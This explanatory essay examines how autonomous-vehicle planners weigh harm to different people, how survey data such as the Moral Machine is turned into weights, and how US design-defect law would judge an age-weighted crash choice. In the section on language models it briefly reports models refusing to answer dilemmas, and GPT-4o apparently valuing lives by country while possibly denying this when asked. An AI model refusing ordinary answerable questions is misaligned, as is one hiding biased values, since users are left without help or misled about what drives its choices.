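# How liability and nondiscrimination law limit the value choices built into autonomous systems

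## What a value setting is and which laws reach it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving, with no human watching the road. Its planner scores the manoeuvres open to the car and picks the one with the best score. Almost every manoeuvre puts somebody at a little risk, so the scoring has to fix how much an injury to one person counts relative to an injury to another. A value setting is the weight or rule that fixes this. An engineer may write it down as a number, or it may come out of training on recorded driving, in which case it isn't written anywhere but still affects which manoeuvre the car picks.

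Other systems also have value settings, such as the programs that rank patients for a donated organ. But lawmakers have addressed these settings most explicitly in cars.

### How a planner chooses

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a research planner whose code is public, which makes it a good example to examine closely. The program generates a batch of trajectories, meaning paths with speeds attached. For each trajectory and each nearby road user, it estimates the probability of a collision and the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts how other road users will move. The harm comes from a formula fitted to US crash records, whose inputs are the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle that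 is hit. The program multiplies probability by harm to get each road user's risk. It then sets aside trajectories that push risk above a fixed ceiling, unless nothing better is available. It adds up the penalties for each remaining trajectory, executes the one with the lowest total and repeats the process a moment later.

Reduced to its core, the sum is:

cost of a manoeuvre = the total, over everyone at risk, of (weight × probability of collision × severity of harm)

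Working planners add terms for delay and comfort. The Geisslinger planner also splits its risk term into several parts. One part counts total risk, another penalises large differences between people's risks, and a third covers only the worst possible injury. A final part discounts the risk to people responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. That discount is a clear example of a value setting, since a person who breaks the rules counts for less than one who keeps them. The designers never let it reach 100%, because the planner would then ignore the rule-breaker. Weights can also apply to whole classes of road user. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes extra weights for pedestrians, cyclists and others without a car body around them.

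The severity estimate is a prediction of injury and damage that can be right or wrong, whereas the weight is a judgement about whose injury matters more, which crash data cannot confirm. The two can favour different people. In a comparable crash, a 70-year-old is about three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, according to figures cited in Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). A planner that used age only to predict harm would therefore steer away from older people, while one that gave extra weight to the young would steer towards older people. Geisslinger and colleagues kept age, gender and quality of life out of their model.

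*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, a Google patent (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), gives a worked example. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give its camera a better view, and the patent assigns that information a value of 30. It then multiplies the magnitude of each possible bad outcome by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian (100,000, at 0.001%) adds 1 to the total risk, a crash with an oncoming vehicle (20,000, at 0.01%) adds 2, being hit from behind (10,000, at 0.03%) adds 3, and a collision with the truck (5,000, at 0.01%) adds 0.5. Losing the sensor views from the present position adds 1.5. Subtracting the total risk of 8 from 30 leaves a net score of 22, which is above the threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes.

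The magnitude assigned to hitting a pedestrian would have to reach 1.3 million for the car to stay behind the truck. But if the car's route included a right turn at the light, changing lanes would interfere with the turn, and the penalty of 50 for that would be enough to keep the car where it was. This penalty is fifty times the figure for the risk of hitting a pedestrian, because the interference is certain and the collision is very unlikely. Goodall, who reprints the table, warns that its magnitudes are only examples and may not match those in any working car.

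### Mostly small risks

The truck example is typical in that nobody is likely to die. Goodall lists ordinary driving choices that carry some risk of a crash: where to position the car in the lane, how much room to leave a pedestrian, and how closely to follow the car in front. Human drivers make these choices by habit, but once software makes them, any imbalance in risk leads to a real difference in who crashes.

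For example, in one scene from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would push the risk above the ceiling. The height of the ceiling determines how much of the passengers' time is traded for the cyclist's safety. Stopping distance is another example. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a robotaxi stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen in a San Francisco crosswalk. Her father said the car had nearly run her over. Waymo, which operates the car, said it would not have hit her. Both could be right about the facts and still disagree about how much distance a car should leave a fallen child.

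Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that could minimise the car's own risk, everyone else's risk, or the average of the two. At one junction, the car turned left ahead of the traffic when minimising its own risk but waited under the other two settings. Compared with minimising the car's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Minimising only everyone else's risk produced the highest overall risk, because it shifted so much onto the car. The settings differed only in whose risk counted, and changing the setting moved risk from one set of people to another. The simulated drivers did not react to the car, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets.

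Dilemmas in which someone is certain to die are rare. Goodall points out that most drivers never have a fatal collision, let alone one with time to reflect on it. But autonomous cars will still be unable to avoid some collisions, because other people will be using the road (Woodman, 2022, *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*).

### The child and the older adult

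An unavoidable-harm situation is one in which every available manoeuvre puts someone at risk of injury or death. Suppose a car can only stay in its lane, with a 0.30 chance of killing a child, or swerve, with a 0.40 chance of killing an older adult. The severity of the harm is the same in both cases, death, so the comparison depends only on probability and weight.

| Weight on the child | Cost of staying | Cost of swerving | What the car does | Expected deaths |
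|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | stays | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | stays | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | swerves | 0.40 |
| 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | swerves | 0.40 |

The car stays on course if the weights are equal but swerves if the child is weighted at 1.5, which raises expected deaths from 0.30 to 0.40. It swerves at any weight above 0.40 divided by 0.30, or about 1.33. Over a thousand such encounters, the equal-weight car would kill about 300 children, and the car with the weight of 1.5 would kill about 400 older adults, a hundred more deaths. The higher death toll does not prove that the weight of 1.5 is wrong. That weight means that two children's deaths are as bad as three older adults' deaths, and plenty of people believe something of the kind.

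*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (Davnall, 2019) raises a serious objection to examples like this one. It argues that a car facing such a choice should always brake in a straight line, because avoiding an obstacle inside the stopping distance takes a sharp swerve, which at speed may make the car lose control, and the sensors are unlikely to supply enough information to justify the risk. The argument doesn't cover collisions with moving vehicles, which self-driving cars do sometimes steer to avoid. CarExpert's *Watch this robot taxi avoid an accident like a human* describes a Waymo taxi getting out of the way of a vehicle heading straight for it.

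The objection seems largely right within its limits. In the running example, swerving is the riskier manoeuvre, and the car swerves only because of the extra weight on the child. But a manufacturer who follows Davnall has still chosen a value setting, which is that the car brakes for whoever is in front of it, regardless of who that is. The physics of emergency braking also doesn't determine how much room the car should have given the cyclist a mile earlier.

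### Where the weights come from

The 1.5 has to come from somewhere, and there are four candidates.

Engineers usually choose the value settings. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, travel time and ethics falls mainly on the designer, and *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) describes how tedious it is for an expert to tune the scoring function by hand.

Surveys are the second. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted their principles equally for the simulation, but said that the real weights should come from a social consensus and that user studies were the next step. The best-known attempt to collect public opinion on such choices is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare.

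Owners could also choose a car's value settings themselves. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* argues for this by analogy with medicine, where doctors do not decide deeply personal questions for patients. On this view, a designer who fixes the settings is paternalistic. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a patient mostly risks their own body, while a car's owner would also be setting the risk for the child in the road.

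Training data is the fourth source, and the hardest to inspect. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the scoring function under which the drivers' choices come out best. The result is a set of learned preferences, which are value settings estimated from people's choices or answers instead of written by an engineer. Five hundred hours of driving will contain many decisions about following distance and almost certainly none about whether to hit a child or an older adult, so such a planner would have to extrapolate from ordinary driving to make that choice.

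Waymo has moved further from human examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the system learns in simulation from rewards and penalties, and that its own driverless mileage now far exceeds the human driving it once relied on. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This check can reject a bad trajectory, but it is less clear what it contributes when every trajectory endangers someone. Lim and Taeihagh's *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (2019) also warns that an algorithm learning from data may pick up correlations that shift risk onto people of a certain age, sex or state of health.

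A tester can measure a learned weight even though it is hidden. The tester can simulate the case of the child and the older adult many times, change the probabilities of death a little each time, and note where the car switches from staying to swerving. If it switches when swerving is 1.5 times as likely to kill as staying, the car has a child weight of 1.5, whatever its designers intended.

### Before the sale and after the harm

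Three bodies of law apply to a weight like this. Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes, and courts apply it after the harm has happened. Nondiscrimination law forbids treating people worse for certain reasons, such as their sex, and in some settings it also forbids neutral rules that unjustifiably disadvantage a protected group. Type approval law requires a vehicle model to be officially certified as meeting technical rules before anyone can buy it. Germany and the EU have used their approval rules to ban weighing personal characteristics such as age.

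The difference in timing changes what the decision-maker can see. An approval authority judges a vehicle model from test results and predictions, with no particular victim to consider. It can compare deaths across all thousand encounters, 300 against 400, and require a different weight before anyone is killed. But it can't be certain of those totals, because the 0.30 and the 0.40 are estimates.

Judging the whole model can also leave the weight entirely unexamined. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan) cites the German ethics code for automated driving, under which licensing is justifiable only if the system promises to reduce harm. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. A fleet with that record would pass such a test with a child weight of either 1.0 or 3.0, because unavoidable-harm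 situations are too rare to change the total noticeably.

A court, by contrast, sees one collision, one death, and usually a family who want to know why. Whichever setting the manufacturer chose, the victim's family can name another that would have spared their relative. If the car swerved, the older adult's family can point out that with equal weights it would have stayed in its lane and their relative would have been in no danger. If the car stayed, the child's family can point out that a weight of 1.5 would have made it swerve. The manufacturer also cannot argue, as a human driver might, that it had to decide in an instant. As Davnall says, the designers made the decision in advance, with all the time they wanted, and it applies to every car built to the design.

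Both kinds of judge need to be able to find the weight. Goodall says one advantage of written risk tables is that investigators can ask for the car's calculations after a crash and trace the logic. This is harder with a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on such systems.

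## How survey answers become driving settings

Surveys can show that most people would rather save a child than an older adult. A planner needs a specific number, because in the running example the car stays in its lane if the child counts for 1.2 and swerves if the child counts for 1.5. Turning survey answers into that number takes several assumptions, some of which matter as much as the answers.

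### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind comes from Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors to their website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, along with two possible outcomes, each of which killed a different group of one to five characters. They clicked on the outcome they preferred. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million of these choices. The dilemmas varied nine attributes:

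| Attribute | Who or what respondents chose between | Worldwide preference |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans or pets | strong, for humans |
| Number | more or fewer characters | strong, for more |
| Age | younger or older | strong, for the younger |
| Sex | women or men | weaker but clear, for women |
| Fitness | fit or large | weaker but clear, for the fit |
| Social status | higher or lower | weaker but clear, for higher status |
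| Legality | people crossing legally or illegally | moderate, for the lawful |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians or passengers | weak, for pedestrians |
| Intervention | staying on course or swerving | weak, for staying |

Each session had 13 dilemmas. Each of the first six attributes was the focus of two dilemmas, and the remaining dilemma was entirely random. The software randomly set the last three attributes in every dilemma, which made about 26 million combinations possible.

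The randomness makes the analysis fairly simple. Someone who saves a boy and lets an elderly man die might be thinking about age, or about the red light the man ignored. But over millions of dilemmas, the red lights fall equally often on both sides. Awad and colleagues could therefore take the dilemmas about age and compare how often each group survived:

effect of age = share of dilemmas in which the younger group survives − share in which the older group survives = 0.49

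This difference is called the average marginal component effect. Since exactly one of the two groups survives, the two shares must be about 74.5% and 25.5%. The same calculation gives only 0.06 for staying on course rather than swerving.

The 0.49 combines comparisons of children with adults, adults with elderly people, and children with elderly people, so it isn't purely a preference for a child over an older adult. The same figure would result if three-quarters of respondents always favoured the young or if everybody favoured them three-quarters of the time. Both its size and the ranking of the nine attributes also depend partly on which dilemmas the designers included. Age dilemmas always set younger characters against older ones. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues expect that adding dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and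 species, and increase the effects of legality, swerving and being a passenger.

The sample was also limited to people who chose to visit the site. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues reweighted the US answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, and most of the effects changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting assumes that, say, a 60-year-old woman who visited the site thinks like one who didn't. They also split respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and both groups in every split favoured the young.

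### Three clusters of countries

The strength of the preferences varied by country. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, calculated the nine effects for each one, and grouped countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

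The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also strongly preferred saving women and fit people, and had a much weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The clusters agreed only on the weak preference for pedestrians and the moderate one for people who cross legally. Some national figures are less reliable because sample sizes ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. But the overall pattern follows known cultural differences. The further a country is from the United States on the World Values Survey, the more its answers tend to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49).

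A single worldwide age weight would be too high for typical Eastern respondents and too low for typical Southern ones, which is one argument for setting the weight by region.

### What the survey's authors recommended

Awad and colleagues did not recommend that cars follow these answers. They described the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young as possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics for policymakers to consider. They wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion and shouldn't treat the data as conclusive evidence of it. In a footnote to the supplement, they added that they were not suggesting cars should discriminate on the basis of any of the survey's classifications.

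One good reason for this caution is that the public can suggest something unethical. Goodall, quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, gave the example of respondents being more willing to save a dog than a criminal.

The most practical advice from Awad and colleagues was that a government that follows the German ethics code in rejecting any distinction based on age must explain its reasons and prepare for a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. They predicted this reaction to a real death from people's choices between cartoon figures. The survey also does not estimate the backlash if a car kills an older adult and it emerges that the manufacturer had given older people's lives less weight.

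### A vote among 1.3 million models

Some of the Moral Machine researchers also helped design a system that would act on its data. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had called the experiment purely descriptive, yet Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, three of its authors, also co-wrote this proposal to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues openly acknowledge the change of purpose, explaining that the website was meant for understanding people and that they later realised its data could also be used to make decisions.

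After collecting the choices, they fit a model to each voter. The model describes an outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many boys or elderly women are involved and whether they are crossing legally. It multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a score. People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the model treats each score as slightly noisy:

probability that a voter prefers outcome A to outcome B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

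Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of 0 into 50%, a gap of 1 into 84% and a gap of 2 into 98%. The software looks for the coefficients that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

The next step is to average all 1.3 million sets of coefficients into one summary model, because a car in an emergency has no time to evaluate them separately. When the car meets a new dilemma, it scores each option with the summary model and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for this type of model, the highest-scoring option is also a winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the car does not need to count votes for each dilemma.

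Noothigattu and colleagues tested the summary model, which averages the individual voters' models, on 3,000 dilemmas. It picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. These figures measure how little the averaging loses, but not how well the individual models match the voters. That match is a real worry because the average voter had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with artificial voters and ten features instead of 23, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. The researchers expect much of the noise in the individual models to cancel out across a million people.

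Voting also turns a majority into a uniform rule. Suppose 74.5% of voters would save a child over an older adult when a car must kill one of them and everything else is equal. A car using this system would save the child every time, not 74.5% of the time.

The car uses the vote only when it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law hasn't settled what it should do. This scheme can easily accommodate a law that dictates the manoeuvre, but a law that only forbids weighing age is harder to accommodate because it doesn't pick one. The vote would still go ahead, and its coefficients would still distinguish boys from elderly men unless someone had equalised them.

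### From 74.5% to a weight

The planner in the running example needs a weight for how many times worse the child's death is than the older adult's. Noothigattu and colleagues warn against calculating such a weight from the ratio of survey preferences, which they consider the main weakness of a similar project on kidney matching. They write that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much. In the running example, dividing 74.5 by 25.5 would set the weight at 2.9 and make the car swerve.

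The percentage reflects how reliably people favour the child, not how much more they value the child's life. If everyone thought a child's life was worth 1% more than an older adult's, and answered without error, they would all save the child. The weight calculated from that 100-to-0 ratio would be infinite, although the right weight would be 1.01.

The voting model offers a better route. Under its formula, a preference of 74.5% corresponds to a gap of about 0.66 between the two scores. This is a difference, and the planner needs a ratio, so it also matters how much the older adult's death lowers the score in the first place. If that cost is D, then:

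weight on the child = (D + 0.66) ÷ D

D can come from another question, such as whether to save two older adults or one. If the model counts each death separately, those two outcomes differ by D. The percentages in the first column below are invented, but the 0.66 comes from the survey's overall age effect.

| Share who would save two older adults over one | D | Weight on the child | What the car does |
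|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1.00 | 1.66 | swerves |
| 91% | 1.32 | 1.50 | swerves |
| 99.9% | 3.00 | 1.22 | stays |

The same answers about age can therefore make the car swerve or stay on course, depending on the answers about the number of lives. The more reliably people prefer saving two lives to saving one, the less the gap of 0.66 matters by comparison.

The planner multiplies the weight by a probability, which also assumes that people see a 40% chance of death as 40% as bad as a certain one. The Moral Machine survey didn't test this, because it presented every death as certain. It also presented every character's age as certain. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that certainty about deaths and ages is technologically unrealistic, and Noothigattu and colleagues list the missing probabilities among the limits of their system.

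Researchers could avoid most of this conversion by asking about risk directly, raising the older adult's risk until respondents split evenly between the two. A tester would probe a car for a hidden weight in the same way.

### An option to treat people equally

All of these calculations rely on answers from respondents who had to choose one group or the other. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that this format hides what people really want, because nobody could answer that a car should ignore age or sex.

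The main study surveyed 2,352 people in the US and UK about how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half could choose only which group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who had the equal option took it. When the groups were children and elderly people, about 80% took the equal option. The close match in the forced version suggests that the extra option caused the difference, not the smaller sample or the simpler questions.

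Bigman and Gray ran two more studies with American participants. In one, they reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), although 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In the other, 89.9% of 993 people would rather allow a car that considers only things like the number of lives than one that also considers personal features such as age, sex and status. This last result is weaker evidence about age than it seems, because neither option suited people who wanted a car to favour children but not the rich.

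They also ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to choose victims by race.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same issue of *Nature*, the Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) agrees that its respondents could not explicitly ask for equality. But it argues that respondents who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and chosen on other grounds, and that if millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. The team also objects that the main study used the word "kill" in its first two options but not in the third, which made equality sound better. Rewording the options reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

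Their reply also includes unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine users could adjust a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning that both sides should be treated equally. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common choice was to treat both sides equally on sex, fitness, social status, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving, but not on age, species, number or legality. The preference for the young remained strong.

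The sliders also aren't neutral, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's own choices in the 13 life-and-death dilemmas they had just completed. The team repeated the analysis using only the sliders that users had moved and got similar results, but a user who moves a slider may still leave it near its starting position.

Both teams' evidence suggests that most people don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or status. The teams disagree about age, perhaps partly because two different questions have been treated as one. A person can want cars to ignore age and still choose to save the child when forced to choose. For that person, age is only a tie-breaker, with a weight barely above 1. With that weight, the car in the running example would stay in its lane.

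### Weights from language models

Developers can also get moral judgements without a survey, by asking a large language model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that built-in safety mechanisms often stopped models from answering Moral Machine dilemmas in initial testing. A car can't withhold a response in this way, because it has to follow some course even when harm is unavoidable.

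When models do answer, the larger ones tend to come closer to the human averages. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 generated dilemmas each. Takemoto calculated the same nine effects for every model and measured their overall distance from the human results. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%, and models that reason at length before answering also came closer.

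Takemoto calls this improved alignment with human preferences, but those preferences come from the Moral Machine's forced choices. A model that matched them perfectly would favour women over men and executives over homeless people, and most respondents rejected such preferences when they could choose equal treatment. The measure also combines nine effects into one distance, so a model could move closer to the human results overall while moving further from them on age.

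Researchers have also found trade-offs that nobody deliberately put into the models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes experiments in which models chose between outcomes involving different quantities of various goods, including lives in different countries. The researchers fitted a curve for each good:

value of N lives in country X = a × ln(N) + b

They then used the curves to work out how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to a given number in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The same model might deny any such preference if asked directly. These exchange rates would still need converting before a planner could use them. The planner's sum counts each additional life in full, but under a logarithmic curve, going from one life to two adds as much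 value as going from 100 to 200.

*Utility Engineering* also tests a remedy, retraining a model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Language models played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data. After retraining, a small model agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2%.

A model may not have one fixed set of value weights. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices to five models in five contexts: answering the question directly, or writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of preferences hardly changed, but the exchange rates did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The outcomes included saving lives in seven world regions, and human life was among the less stable categories.

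When Trhlik and colleagues varied the context, the smallest model's answers shifted least, typically by a factor of 1.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's shifted most, by a factor of 3.68. This seems to conflict with Takemoto's finding that larger models give more uniform results, probably because Takemoto gave every model the same prompt. Larger models may agree more with one another on a fixed question and still change their answers more when the task changes.

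Trhlik and colleagues did not test age. But if a model's weight on a child varied between contexts by the typical factor of 2.47, it could be 1.0 in one context and 2.47 in another. The car would then stay in its lane in the first context and swerve in the second. A tester would therefore have to measure that weight with the prompt that runs in the car.

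## How design-defect tests judge a value setting

Suppose the car with the child weight of 1.5 swerves and kills the older adult, and the family sues the manufacturer. Every car of that model has the same weight in its software, so the family has to argue that the design itself was bad. Lawyers call this a design defect, unlike a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bolt in one car out of ten thousand. Most American product liability law is state law, and states mainly use two tests for design defects.

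### The two tests

Both tests appear in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), which gave injured people two ways to prove a design defect. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a university construction site when its load of lumber seemed to tip. Co-workers shouted to him to jump, and when he did, a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts testified that the loader needed a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, which are arms that brace a machine against the ground. The manufacturer's experts replied that seat belts would have made it harder to get out in an emergency. The jury found for the manufacturer, but California's highest court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly.

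Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. A jury may consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove under the risk-utility test that the benefits outweigh the risks.

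Most other states are closer to section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of state law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person must identify the alternative. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, report that in the overwhelming majority of states a design claim reaches a jury only with plausible proof of one. They drafted the section, so they are not neutral observers. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, makes the more modest claim that about half the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer expectations test. The two accounts are compatible,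 because a judge can instruct the jury on consumer expectations and still require proof of an alternative design first.

The consumer expectations test works well when a product malfunctions. Marchant and Bazzi point out in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that most jurors would not expect a properly working autonomous car to break a traffic rule and cause a crash. But a car that swerves away from a child and hits an older adult has done what its designers intended, and it is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects of it. The older adult's family can say that nobody expects a car to leave its lane and hit someone, but the child's family could have made a similar argument if the car had kept going.

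Surveys don't settle this either, because people's answers about age depend on whether they are offered equal treatment as an option. Tobriner concedes that in many situations consumers would not know what to expect, because they have no idea how safe the product could be. Twerski and Henderson are harsher, arguing that when a product performs as intended and still hurts someone, jurors can rely only on their own life experience, and the verdict depends on their whim.

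### What the alternative would cost

The risk-utility test gives a jury more to work with. Twerski and Henderson explain that section 2(b) restates, in plain words, a formula for negligence that the judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is due when:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. The Supreme Court of California used the same comparison in *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.*, which concerned an earth-moving machine whose driver could not see a man 1 to 48 feet behind it. A jury could weigh the chance and gravity of hitting someone against the burden of fitting two rearview mirrors, and conclude that the manufacturer should have fitted them.

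In the running example, the alternative design is the same planner with the child's weight reduced from 1.5 to 1.0. The car would then have stayed in its lane, and expected deaths would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.30. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the change is worth $1 million each time a car meets this situation. The burden looks tiny by comparison, since only one number changes. Marchant and Bazzi warn that a plaintiff's expert will often be able to describe the alternative as a few extra lines of code, at almost no cost per car.

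This accounting leaves something out, though. With equal weights, the car puts the child at a 0.30 risk of death that the original design avoided. That is a drawback of the alternative and belongs in B. Tobriner discusses a similar problem in an earlier case about a car that exploded because of where its fuel tank was. The court in that case had to consider whether moving the tank would have created a greater danger in other, more common accidents. With the child's risk included, and the trivial cost of the code ignored, the comparison becomes:

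B = 0.30 deaths; P × L = 0.40 deaths

The precaution is still required, so the age-weighted design still looks defective. But the margin is only 0.10, and it depends on counting the two deaths as equal losses.

The same comparison protects a manufacturer that uses equal weights. If its car stays in the lane and kills the child, the family can propose a weight of 1.5 as the alternative design, which would have removed a 0.30 risk of death but added a 0.40 risk. Under the risk-utility test, the alternative has to be better for everyone at risk taken together, even if it would have spared the child. So if courts count lives, equal weights are the only setting a manufacturer can defend against both families.

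### Lives or life-years

The manufacturer's best defence is to count years of life lost instead of lives lost. Suppose the child would otherwise have lived another 70 years and the older adult another 12.

| | Equal weights: the car stays | Child weighted at 1.5: the car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a death | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Years the victim would lose | 70 | 12 |
| Expected deaths | 0.30 | 0.40 |
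| Expected life-years lost | 21 | 4.8 |

Counted in life-years, the age-weighted design is more than four times better. Over a thousand encounters, it saves 16,200 years of life but results in a hundred extra deaths. By this measure, the proposed alternative would lose 21 life-years to save 4.8, so the precaution isn't required. The age-weighted design therefore isn't defective, and the equal-weight car looks defective instead.

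This is a serious argument, but it also counts against the manufacturer's weight of 1.5. If only life-years matter, the right weight on the child is 70 divided by 12, or about 5.8. Suppose that in a different encounter staying again has a 0.30 chance of killing the child, but swerving has a 0.60 chance of killing the older adult. A car with a weight of 1.5 stays, because 1.5 times 0.30 is 0.45, which is less than 0.60. But staying loses an expected 21 life-years, while swerving loses 7.2. If the child dies, the family can use the manufacturer's defence from the first case against it. Any weight between 1 and 5.8 gives the wrong answer in some encounters, whether the court counts lives or life-years. A manufacturer could avoid this by using 5.8, but then it would have to tell a jury that its cars will accept nearly six times the risk to an older person to spare a child.

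American courts don't seem to have chosen between the two units in design-defect cases. Tobriner lists the gravity of the danger among the factors without saying how to measure it, and section 2(b) refers only to risks of harm. Until now, courts have had little need to choose, because a feature such as a rearview mirror protects the old and the young alike. Judges consider how long a victim would have lived when they calculate damages, but that is a separate question from whether the product was defective.

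Regulators have had to decide more directly whether the value of saving a life depends on age. The US Department of Transportation, which also sets vehicle safety standards, puts the same value on preventing a death at any age. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency dropped an alternative method that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less, after protests against what critics called a "senior death discount". Scholars disagree about whether age should count. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that regulators should count life-years, since saving a young person usually produces more welfare than saving an old one. One reply is that an older adult with 12 years left stands to lose all of them, and that a person's claim not to be killed doesn't weaken with age.

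A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on life-years as a defence. A court that accepted them would be telling jurors that a design can be reasonably safe because the people it kills are old. The defence also assumes that the car has the figures of 70 and 12, but it has only a camera-based estimate of two strangers' ages and no information about their health. If those estimates are often wrong, the total falls below 16,200 years.

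### People outside the car

Neither the child nor the older adult bought the car, and product liability law could have been limited to buyers. Peters (1969), in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, extended it to bystanders in California. A buyer can choose a reputable manufacturer and inspect the product, while a person in another car can do neither. *Giberson v. Ford Motor Co*, a Missouri decision, quotes the resulting principle that bystanders should, if anything, get more protection than consumers or users. Tobriner likewise includes bystanders among the people for whom a design can be unsafe.

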